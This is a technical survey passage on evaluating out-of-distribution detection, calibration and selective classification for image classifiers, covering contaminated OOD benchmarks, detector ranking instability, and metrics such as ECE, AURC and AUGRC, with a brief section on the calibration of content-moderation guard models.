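An OOD test set can also contain images that are not OOD under any definition. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) count an image as OOD for ImageNet only if it shows no object from any of the thousand ImageNet classes, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of twelve datasets that researchers use as OOD data for ImageNet. In three of the datasets, more than half of the inspected images showed an object from an ImageNet class.

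Some of this contamination comes from overlapping classes, such as "hayfield" in the scene collection Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the classes don't overlap, but an image still shows something from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra in a texture class called "striped".

Contamination penalises good classifiers in particular. One test image shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, but the oranges behind it do belong to one. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the evaluation recorded a false positive. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and was credited with detecting an out-of-distribution image.

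If c is the share of contaminated images, a the share of those that the detector accepts, and f its false positive rate on the truly unfamiliar images, then:

measured FPR95 = c × a + (1 − c) × f

A perfect detector has f = 0 and accepts about 95% of images with familiar objects, so its measured FPR95 would be about 0.95c. The table compares this figure, calculated from Bitterwolf and colleagues' estimates of c, with Rozumnyi and colleagues' best results using EVA02-L.

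| Dataset | Images with familiar objects | FPR95 of a perfect detector | Best FPR95 of 21 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% | 25.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54% | 40.2% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 51% | 30.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 40% | 33.1% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 30% | 48.2% |

On the first four datasets, the winning detector has a lower FPR95 than a perfect one would. On Places, it accepted at most 43% of the images with familiar objects, perhaps because many of those objects are small or partly hidden. Choosing the detector with the lowest FPR95 on such a set can therefore favor one that wrongly rejects images with familiar objects. The shares of images with familiar objects come from samples of 400, with a margin of about five points. The two papers may also have used slightly different versions of some datasets, but the gap on Places is too large for either to explain.

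Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid this problem. They chose 64 classes, 35 of them from Species, and inspected every image themselves. Alongside each image, they saw the five ImageNet classes that a vision transformer ranked most likely, so they didn't have to remember all thousand class names. They discarded any image that contained an object from an ImageNet class, and any they were unsure about. They also interpreted the class names broadly. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet has a class named "orangutan", even though the scientific name given for that class covers only the Bornean species.

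They also cleaned their samples of four popular datasets and retested the baseline detector and one that used Mahalanobis distance. This is the distance from an input's embedding to the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely the training embeddings spread in each direction. The contaminated sets had understated both detectors' performance and the advantage of Mahalanobis distance over the baseline. After cleaning, FPR95 on Species fell by 25.6 points for the baseline and 33.2 for Mahalanobis distance, and on Places by 19.6 and 26.3.

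Current benchmarks still have this problem. OpenOOD v1.5 gives SSB-hard and NINCO equal weight in its near-OOD average for ImageNet, although about two fifths of the images in SSB-hard contain objects from the training classes.

### A test set made from labelling errors

While cleaning removes familiar objects from out-of-distribution data, Rozumnyi and colleagues searched in-distribution data for unfamiliar ones. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. It left 2,597 without a class, marking 474 as belonging to no ImageNet class and 2,123 as uncertain.

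Two trained annotators examined each of these images independently. They had a description from a multimodal language model, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and two lists of ImageNet classes that the image might be confused with. A third annotator joined them to discuss disagreements, and they dropped an image if the three could not agree. They accepted an image as OOD only if they could name what it showed and no ImageNet class appeared anywhere in it. One accepted image shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

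Of the 2,597 images, 655 passed, 962 contained an ImageNet class, and 980 remained ambiguous. The annotators found a valid ImageNet object even in 197 of the 474 images that ReImageNet had placed outside every class, so careful people evidently disagree quite often about which images are OOD.

The result, Fi-ImageNet-1k, is much harder than earlier sets. With EVA02-L, the best FPR95 among the 21 detectors was 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. The lowest FPR95 across all eight ImageNet classifiers tested was 64.4%. The set has only 655 images, but the margin of error is just under four points, far too small to explain the gap between the two sets.

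The images are difficult largely because of how they were chosen. Human reviewers had already accepted each one as a member of the wrong ImageNet class, so each resembles a class in the training set. More than half show a close relative of the originally labeled class, such as another breed or species. The images were also collected the same way as the rest of ImageNet, so a detector can't exploit differences in photographic style between sources. Similar errors in the training set are another likely cause. The 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set, and the same rate among the 1.2 million training images would mean that every ImageNet classifier is trained to assign about 16,000 images of objects outside the ImageNet classes to one of those classes.

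A test set selected for difficulty may reflect how its images were chosen rather than how well detectors work. The older ImageNet-O, for example, contains images chosen because a particular ResNet-50 misclassified them with high confidence, so that network was bound to do badly. EVA02-L has an FPR95 of 18.0% on ImageNet-O, about what contamination alone would produce. Fi-ImageNet-1k is less circular because its images were chosen using people's mistakes, not detectors' scores. Detectors' failures on it are therefore real, but the 65.0% still describes only unfamiliar images that a person has mistaken for a familiar class.

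How much this matters depends on how common such images are in practice. The Fi-ImageNet-1k and NINCO figures come from the same network and the same detector, a refinement of Mahalanobis distance. If one in twenty unfamiliar images resembled those in Fi-ImageNet-1k and the rest resembled those in NINCO, the overall FPR95 would be 0.05 × 65.0 + 0.95 × 16.9, or 19.3%. In an application that sorts similar species, it could be close to 65%.

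Which set looks hardest also depends on the metric. Fi-ImageNet-1k is much harder than the next hardest set, ImageNet-1K-OOD, by FPR95 (65.0% vs. 48.2%), but slightly easier by AUROC (84.2% vs. 83.3%). Contamination probably lowers the AUROC for ImageNet-1K-OOD, however.

A further experiment used SigLIP2, a model that embeds images and text in a shared space. Each image's score was its total similarity to the thousand ImageNet names, divided by its total similarity to those names and a list of other names. With a list of about 19,600 names that a language model had proposed as near relatives of the ImageNet classes, FPR95 was 51.3%. When Rozumnyi and colleagues instead supplied the 522 correct names of the unfamiliar objects, FPR95 fell to 6.0%. No real detector could have that list, but the result shows that the embeddings contained nearly all the necessary information, and that the missing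 part was which unfamiliar objects to look for.

### The case against the usual detectors

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the trouble lies deeper than the test sets. Their argument has four premises:

1. An OOD detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, for example from a new class.
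2. The common methods take a classifier trained only on familiar classes and measure something else, either how far the input's embedding is from the training embeddings or how uncertain the classifier is about the label.
3. Training rewards the classifier only for distinguishing familiar classes from each other, so an unfamiliar input can have an entirely ordinary embedding.
4. A familiar input can be ambiguous, and an unfamiliar one can strongly resemble a single class, so uncertainty about the label is not uncertainty about the input's origin.

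They conclude that these methods make errors that no better scoring formula can remove.

For the third premise, they trained a small network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on images of dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and the dog and cat embeddings overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

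They also estimated the best any detector could do with the embeddings of real ImageNet classifiers. They trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar embeddings, although a real detector never has the unfamiliar ones to train on. On ImageNet-OOD, a set whose creators had checked every image, even this classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect with the largest network in the study. Ordinary detectors did worse, partly because they give weight to irrelevant directions in the embedding. Keeping only the directions that best separated a given OOD set from ImageNet raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and plants.

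The evidence for the fourth premise is more mixed. Many ImageNet images show objects from several classes, so a classifier is rightly uncertain about them. Detectors based on uncertainty could hardly separate these images from ImageNet-OOD (AUROC of about 0.6), which is strong evidence. The same detectors did no better than chance on the "striped" class of the textures dataset, but this evidence is weaker because Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that the class often shows zebras, which a classifier can correctly recognise with confidence.

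A third example used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its FPR95 was above 95% on SNLI, another dataset for the same task. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so by Zhang and colleagues' standard its sentences are covariate-shifted familiar inputs, which a detector should accept.

Li and colleagues also consider several remedies. One, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be uncertain about a sample of unfamiliar images. It improved detection on most of the sets with new classes, but it lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. Another is to add an "anything else" class. They trained one network with the familiar classes "keyboard" and "porcupine", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It detected bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

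A detector can instead model the probability of each input under the training distribution, p(x), and flag improbable inputs, but even a perfect model of p(x) need not give the best detector. Li and colleagues show this with a simple example in which familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones have mean 2 and the same spread. Using the correct model of the familiar inputs means flagging numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Flagging only high numbers gives 0.921, the best possible result because it ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio of the two distributions, but it requires knowing that unfamiliar inputs tend to be higher.

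Defenders of the usual methods can reply that a measurement can be useful without being identical to its target. A classifier trained on three classes learns little about dogs, but one trained on a thousand must learn a lot about what objects look like. That may be why EVA02-L can reject about 83% of NINCO while accepting 95% of familiar images. The "irreducible" error might also be reducible, because a classifier more flexible than a linear one might separate the same embeddings better.

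The best evidence for this reply is in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026). *One Model, Many Behaviors* tests whether detectors merely pick out inputs that confuse the classifier, by measuring AUROC separately for familiar images the classifier got right and those it got wrong.

| AUROC (%) | Right familiar images vs OOD | Wrong familiar images vs OOD | Right vs wrong familiar images |
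|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.7 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| KNN | 89.1 | 84.0 | 63.2 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 | 50.0 |

The baseline behaves much as Li and colleagues predict, confusing hard familiar images with unfamiliar ones. GRAM, which looks for unusual correlations in the network's intermediate layers, is useless for finding the classifier's errors, but it separates unfamiliar images from misclassified familiar ones as well as from correctly classified ones. The fourth premise therefore counts against only some of the common methods. These averages include easy OOD sets such as handwritten digits, so they are weaker evidence about hard cases like dogs and cats.

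The remaining objection is about which differences matter. In both the experiment with selected directions and the one with the 522 names, detection improved greatly once the detector had information about the unfamiliar inputs. Without that information, a detector has to assume something about what the inputs will be like, and its score on one OOD set measures how well that assumption fits that set.

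### Rankings that change with the network

Rankings can also change when the test data stay the same and only the classifier's training differs. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed. The network's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points, but KNN's AUROC against house numbers varied by 50 points, so KNN could be the best or the worst of seven detectors. When they kept one trained network and drew new random samples of the house numbers, KNN's AUROC varied by less than one point. A confidence interval based on the number of test images therefore omits the variation between training runs, which is the larger source of uncertainty.

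Detector scores also varied between three publicly available variants of the same network design. The variants' accuracies were between 92.9% and 94.5%, but one detector's AUROC against house numbers ranged from 70.1% to 89.0%. KNN ranked first on that test with two variants, and another detector ranked first with the third. The top-ranked detector could also depend on the epoch at which training stopped. By comparison, Szyc and colleagues note that the best and second-best detectors in the first OpenOOD benchmark were only 0.1 to 2.5 points apart.

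The 50-point range is probably not typical. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 three times, and KNN's average AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points on near-OOD data and 0.1 on far-OOD data. Some training set-ups are evidently much more stable than others, and readers can't tell which kind a paper used if it reports only one run.

In a larger study of training recipes, Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods, using eight OOD datasets. Over all the results, classifier accuracy had almost no rank correlation with AUROC (0.04) or FPR95 (−0.04), although researchers have often assumed that a more accurate classifier is a better basis for OOD detection. The table gives averages for six of the versions, from the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*.

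| Training recipe | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.6% | 70.6% | 73.2% |
| Original | 76.2% | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| AugMix (altered training images) | 77.6% | 89.7% | 40.8% |
| timm C2 | 80.0% | 83.4% | 47.5% |
| timm A1 | 80.1% | 84.7% | 57.9% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% | 62.9% |

Accuracy and detection are related across the 56 versions, even though the overall correlation is near zero. Among the 29 versions less accurate than the original, the rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC is about 0.74. Among the original and the 26 more accurate versions, it is about −0.58, so the two trends largely cancel out. Krumpl and colleagues report much weaker correlations for the two ranges, 0.38 and −0.08, apparently because they pooled the results of all detectors and datasets, which vary much more between detectors and datasets than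 between networks.

Several of the most accurate versions get their accuracy from techniques such as blending training images together, which also compress the embeddings and make familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. AugMix raises accuracy without this side effect, so the decline at the top doesn't mean that accuracy itself does harm. The ranking of the two timm recipes in the table also depends on the metric, since A1 has the better AUROC and C2 the better FPR95.

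Krumpl and colleagues then estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in AUROC. The type of OOD data accounted for 34%, and the combination of network and detector for 21%. The choice of detector, which most papers in the field set out to compare, accounted for only 7% by itself. Some of the best detectors on the original ResNet-50, including ASH, lost much of their advantage on other versions, which suggests that their developers had fitted them to the standard recipe.

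The network's architecture and pretraining also matter. Zhang and colleagues found that ASH did much worse on vision transformers than on ResNet-50. *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) found that even among vision transformers, the type of pretraining strongly affects which detector works well.

Software can also change a detector's ranking. GRAM was among the worst detectors for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, with a near-OOD AUROC of 61.7%, but had the second-best average rank in Krumpl and colleagues' study. They used an implementation that follows the original method more closely, along with more networks and some additional OOD datasets. Anyone choosing a detector from a published ranking should therefore retest it on the network and software they plan to use, with the kind of unfamiliar inputs they expect.

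## Confidence, abstention and the detection of errors

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labels a strongly brightened photograph of a cat but mislabels an unaltered photograph of a frog. The classifier's accuracy on images brightened this way is only 37.9%. An OOD test that counts brightened images as out-of-distribution rewards a detector for rejecting the cat and accepting the frog, whereas most operators want the detector to accept the correct prediction and reject the wrong one.

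At a milder brightness, the classifier's accuracy is 80.4%, compared with 93.7% on unaltered images. In a test with 1,000 images of each kind, a detector that separates the two kinds perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, would reject all the brightened images, including 804 that the classifier labelled correctly. It would accept all the unaltered images, including 63 that the classifier mislabelled. About four fifths of its rejections would be unnecessary, and it would miss about a quarter of the classifier's errors.

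### Novelty, error and ignorance

An operator may want to detect unfamiliar inputs, wrong answers, or answers that a better classifier would have improved on. Some inputs have no certain label, so even an ideal classifier makes mistakes. The risk of an input is the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong. The part that an ideal classifier would also face is aleatoric uncertainty, and the rest is regret, which measures the classifier's own ignorance:

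risk = aleatoric uncertainty + regret

In the table, the blurred animal is one that 60% of people call a cat and 40% a dog.

| Input | Classifier's answer | Unfamiliar? | Risk | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightened cat | Cat | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred animal | Cat | No | 0.4 | 0 |
| Blurred animal | Dog | No | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Clear frog | Ship | No | 1 | 1 |

A novelty detector should flag only the brightened cat. An error detector should flag the frog first, then the blurred animal, whichever label the classifier gave it. A detector of ignorance should not flag the blurred animal if the classifier labelled it "cat", because no amount of training would give a better answer.

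Research on OOD detection often confuses these aims. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that most papers in the field say their main purpose is to detect a classifier's errors, but then test whether a detector recognises outliers, regardless of whether the classifier got them right. The two aims partly coincide when the outliers come from new classes, since the classifier's predictions for them are always wrong. Even then, an OOD test penalises a detector for giving a suspicious score to an in-distribution image that the classifier mislabelled.

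Whether misclassified images count as familiar can change which detector performs better. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares the baseline, which uses the highest class probability, with GradNorm, a detector based on gradients. The baseline's FPR95 was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when all ImageNet validation images counted as familiar, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did.

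### Calibration

Confidence is the probability that a classifier assigns to its own answer. A classifier is calibrated if this number can be taken literally, so that 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

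ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another version sums the squared errors of all the class probabilities. Lower is better for both measures.

Calibration and ranking are separate properties. Suppose two classifiers each get 80 of 100 answers right:

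| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its 80 right answers | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Confidence in its 20 wrong answers | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| AUROC for right against wrong answers | 1 | 0.5 |
| ECE | 0.21 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.147 | 0.160 |

A's confidence scores rank its answers perfectly but are badly calibrated, while B's are perfectly calibrated but do not separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score combines the two faults, because it equals the mean squared calibration gap plus the mean of a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy at each level of confidence. All of A's score comes from the first term and all of B's from the second. A's fault is easier to repair, because a formula that keeps the order of the scores could turn 0.95 into 1 and 0.85 into 0, whereas no formula applied to the scores can separate B's answers, which all have the same confidence.

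Classifier B shows that uninformative predictions can have a perfect ECE. This is the metric's best-known flaw, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists it first. Binning causes other problems. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines ECE as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured at each exact level of confidence. Bins only approximate this. Suppose half of the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.92 and are always right, and half have a confidence of 0.98 and are right 90% of the time. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so it adds nothing to the binned ECE, although the confidence is off by 0.08 in each half. Small test sets inflate the binned ECE, because chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling.

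Guard models tend to be poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on twelve datasets and found that most were overconfident. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. On jailbreak prompts, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

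Overconfidence cannot explain most of that last figure. An F1 of 92.8% implies an accuracy of at least 86.6%, and overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the error rate, here at most 13.4 points. If both figures describe the same prompts, at least 21 points must come from underconfidence, where WildGuard was right more often than its confidence suggested. ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence, which is fairly harmless, from dangerous overconfidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) therefore also measures the share of inputs that a guard gets wrong with a confidence above 90%.

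A model with a low ECE can also be a poor moderator. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked general-purpose language models whether to flag each of about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged almost everything, including 85% of the benign items. It was therefore nearly always right on harmful items, where its ECE was only 0.030, but its ECE on benign items was 0.730.

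Hu then applied temperature scaling, fitting one constant per model. This reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision or the order of the confidences. A developer can therefore greatly improve a model's reported calibration without making it any better at detecting its own errors.

### Coverage and selective risk

An operator can have a classifier abstain when its confidence is low, for example by sending every answer below a confidence threshold to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the classifier does not abstain, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. At a threshold of 0.9, classifier A has a coverage of 0.80 and a selective risk of zero. Classifier B has an expected selective risk of 0.20 at any coverage, because it can only abstain at random. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls.

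Performance on accepted answers and the share of answers accepted are each hard to interpret alone. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a version of a guard, trained without a calibration step, that had a high F1 on the answers it accepted, but it accepted only a small share of easy cases and would have deferred most of the rest. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), a second model estimates how likely a guard's decision is to be right. With a 10% limit on selective risk, it accepted about 36% of the decisions of one guard, Qwen3Guard, and left the rest for review.

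A threshold that meets a risk limit on one sample may exceed it on new data, even data of the same kind. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) allowed a threshold only if a cautious upper bound on its selective risk stayed within the limit. The bounds for all 315 candidate rules hold at once with 95% confidence. For a 5% limit, this requires at least 171 accepted calibration images if none are misclassified, and more if any are. With 1,000 calibration images, a score based on the spread of the class probabilities accepted 84.8% of the test images, of which 2.05% were misclassified. This error rate is below the 5% limit because the guarantee requires a cautious bound.

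The same experiment tested whether a typical novelty signal, the distance from an image's embedding to the average embedding for its predicted class, could detect errors. Its AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.822, compared with 0.923 for the highest class probability. With 250 calibration images, no distance threshold met the 5% limit. Adding distance to two confidence scores reduced the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. The experiment used one simple kind of distance and one network trained once, and Gogulapati makes no claim about unfamiliar data.

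### AURC and AUGRC

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises performance across all confidence thresholds in one number, and lower is better. On a test set, it is the average of the selective risks obtained by accepting the most confident answer, then the two most confident, and so on. Suppose a classifier gives ten answers and one is wrong. If the wrong answer is the most confident, the selective risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to 1/10, and their average is 0.293. If it is the second most confident, the first term becomes 0 and the average falls to 0.193.

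Traub, Bungert and colleagues argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) that this drop is far too large for a swap of two neighbours. They replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of inputs instead of the number accepted. The area under the new curve is called AUGRC. In the example, generalised risk is 0 until the classifier accepts the error and 0.1 from then on.

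| Place of the one error, by confidence | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 2nd | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| 5th | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| 9th | 0.021 | 0.02 |
| 10th | 0.010 | 0.01 |

The AUGRC column is a simple average over the ten steps. Joining the points with straight lines gives 0.095 and 0.085 for the first two rows, as does Traub and colleagues' own formula. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) notes that the choice between the two methods can change a comparison. The simple average adds the same small amount for every error, so the choice matters when two classifiers make different numbers of errors.

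*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the weight that AURC gives to each error in large test sets. If G is the share of answers with lower confidence than the error, the weight is −ln(1 − G). An error more confident than 99% of answers has a weight of 4.6, and one more confident than half of them has a weight of 0.69. AUGRC uses G itself as the weight, so the first error counts about twice as much as the second, compared with nearly seven times as much in AURC.

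Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

1. It should reflect both the classifier's accuracy and how well confidence ranks its errors.
2. Improving either of these while the other stays fixed should improve the score.
3. The ranking part should depend on how many pairs of right and wrong answers are in the wrong order, as AUROC does.
4. It should work with any confidence score, including one that is not a probability.
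5. It should work with other definitions of error, such as one that weights classes equally.

AUROC for errors fails the first requirement because it ignores accuracy, and AURC fails the second and third. AUGRC meets all five. When every error counts equally, it depends only on accuracy and on the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

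A hypothetical example with two classifiers, each giving twenty answers, shows how AURC breaks the second rule. Classifier C makes two errors, which are its most and least confident answers. Classifier D makes three errors, which are its ninth, tenth and eleventh most confident answers.

| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| AUROC for right against wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.47 |
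| AURC | 0.182 | 0.116 |
| AUGRC | 0.050 | 0.079 |

D is less accurate than C and ranks its errors slightly worse, yet it has the better AURC. This result can be reasonable, because an operator who accepts only the eight most confident answers gets no errors from D and one from C. C is the better choice only at a coverage of 50% or more. As with AUPR and AUROC, the right weighting depends on which end of the ranking the operator will use. The argument for AUGRC is strongest when no one has chosen a coverage yet, as in general comparisons of methods.

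The choice between AURC and AUGRC matters on real data. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and on five of them the three best scores changed when AUGRC replaced AURC. Both rankings were fairly stable when the test data were resampled, so the changes were not mainly noise. On CIFAR-10, one method had a better AURC than another that was more accurate and ranked its errors better. This was caused by a few confident errors, out of 446 errors in total, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC can therefore penalise a classifier heavily for flaws in the test set.

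*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out a limitation of AUGRC. If two confidence scores belong to the same classifier, accuracy is the same for both, so AUGRC always ranks them in the same order as AUROC. Reporting both metrics then adds no independent evidence.

AURC is still widely used. Jaeger and colleagues, three of whom later helped develop AUGRC, had recommended it two years earlier. They used it to compare methods from several fields on familiar images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subclasses and new classes. No method beat the highest class probability, or an average of it over several runs of the network, across all these conditions.

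Jaeger and colleagues' results for Mahalanobis distance, with a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, are typical. On unfamiliar subclasses of the familiar classes, such as a new kind of tree, its AURC was 0.158, worse than the baseline's 0.070. On new classes from Tiny ImageNet, it beat the baseline, with 0.222 against 0.255. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that OOD methods lead only on new classes that are very different from the familiar ones. This slightly understates the performance of Mahalanobis distance, which also beat the baseline on the more similar classes of CIFAR-10, with 0.219 against 0.238.

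They also found that rounding can lower the baseline's score. A very accurate network gives many answers a probability so close to 1 that standard 32-bit numbers round it to exactly 1, so those answers can't be ranked against each other. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. Some published advantages over the baseline may therefore be due to rounding.

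### The best score for each task

Paplhám and colleagues compare the tasks that researchers use to test whether a method knows what it doesn't know. One of these is active learning, in which a model picks the unlabelled inputs whose labels would improve it most. Each task has a different ideal score:

| Task | Ideal score for an input |
|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Likelihood ratio of OOD to ID inputs |
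| Abstaining to avoid errors | Risk |
| Abstaining to avoid regret | Regret |
| Active learning, one label at a time | Expected drop in the retrained model's error on all inputs |

The third task comes from *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025). Paplhám and colleagues prove that it and the second are the two ends of one family. Suppose an operator wants the highest coverage that keeps both the average risk and the average regret of accepted inputs within set limits. Let A be an input's aleatoric uncertainty and E its regret, so that its risk is A + E. If μ₁ is the price of using up the risk limit and μ₂ the price of using up the regret limit, the best rule accepts an input when μ₁(A + E) + μ₂E is low enough. Dividing by 2μ₁ + μ₂ gives the form in the theorem:

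accept if (1 − λ)A + λE ≤ τ, where λ = (μ₁ + μ₂) / (2μ₁ + μ₂)

λ always lies between 1/2 and 1, because regret uses up both limits and aleatoric uncertainty only one. If only risk matters, λ is 1/2 and the rule rejects the inputs with the highest risk. If only regret matters, λ is 1. Consider an image that people divide evenly among four classes, with a risk of 0.75 and no regret, and another that 65% of people call a cat and 35% a dog, which the classifier calls a dog. The second has a risk of 0.65 and a regret of 0.30. The first is the one to reject at λ = 1/2, and the second at λ = 1.

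Calculating regret requires knowing how likely each label is for each image, so the experiments used datasets in which several people had labelled every image. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. The DCIC collection covers subjects such as plankton and trees, and APPA-REAL contains guesses at people's ages. Paplhám and colleagues ranked the fourteen methods mentioned earlier on each task. The table gives the rank correlation between the regret ranking and each of the other rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

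| Dataset | OOD detection, near and far | Active learning | Abstaining to avoid errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 and 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| DCIC (median) | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.64 and 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

Some methods ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another. Fourteen methods are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. If they were a random sample of methods, an observed correlation of 0.18 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.65. But when the regret ranking on CIFAR-10H was repeated with a different random seed, its correlation with the original was 0.93, so instability doesn't explain the disagreement.

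In active learning on DCIC and APPA-REAL, even choosing images by their true regret generally led to worse models than choosing them by ordinary uncertainty scores. On DCIC, it did about as well as random choice or worse. Regret measures how wrong the model is about one image, not how much labelling that image would improve its answers on many images.

The close match between regret and error detection depends on the data. On CIFAR-10H, most of the risk is regret, so ranking images by either gives almost the same order. When Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on the full range of people's labels instead of one label per image, regret made up a smaller share of the risk. On one tree dataset, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 for these networks and 0.98 for networks trained on single labels. A better classifier can therefore make the distinction between error and ignorance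 more important. The study used only one network design per dataset and treated disagreement between people as the true uncertainty of the label.

### Separate scores for novelty and error

If detecting novelty and detecting errors need different scores, a classifier can use both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose accepting an answer only if a novelty score and a confidence score each pass a separate threshold. They test this on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, and count an accepted answer as an error if the image is unfamiliar or the label is wrong.

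Their two measures extend F1 and AURC. DS-F1 (DS stands for double scoring) is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. Precision here is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of familiar images that the classifier accepts and labels correctly. DS-AURC uses the lowest selective risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each level of coverage, with coverage calculated on familiar images only.

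The table shows AURC for single scores and DS-AURC for pairs, using a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. Confidence here is the highest class probability.

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 0.203 | 0.368 |
| KNN alone | 0.221 | 0.347 |
| GRAM alone | 0.536 | 0.549 |
| Confidence and KNN | 0.197 | 0.335 |
| Confidence and GRAM | 0.201 | 0.313 |

GRAM is by far the worst of the three when used alone, but it gives the best result on far-OOD data when combined with confidence. This fits the earlier finding that GRAM detects unfamiliar images but not the classifier's errors, so it adds information that confidence lacks. The gains are much smaller on near-OOD data, where the best DS-F1 over all the novelty scores tested was 0.25 points above the F1 of confidence alone, compared with 2.1 points on far-OOD data. On ImageNet, adding Mahalanobis distance reduced AURC from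 0.241 to 0.226 on near-OOD data and from 0.098 to 0.077 on far-OOD data.

Double scoring can't do worse than single scoring on these measures, because one of the two thresholds can always be set to accept everything. Li, Sha and colleagues present this as a guarantee, but it also means some improvement is certain to appear whether or not the second score is useful. For both measures, the thresholds are chosen using the test labels, and a search over pairs of thresholds has more chances to fit the test set than a search over single thresholds.

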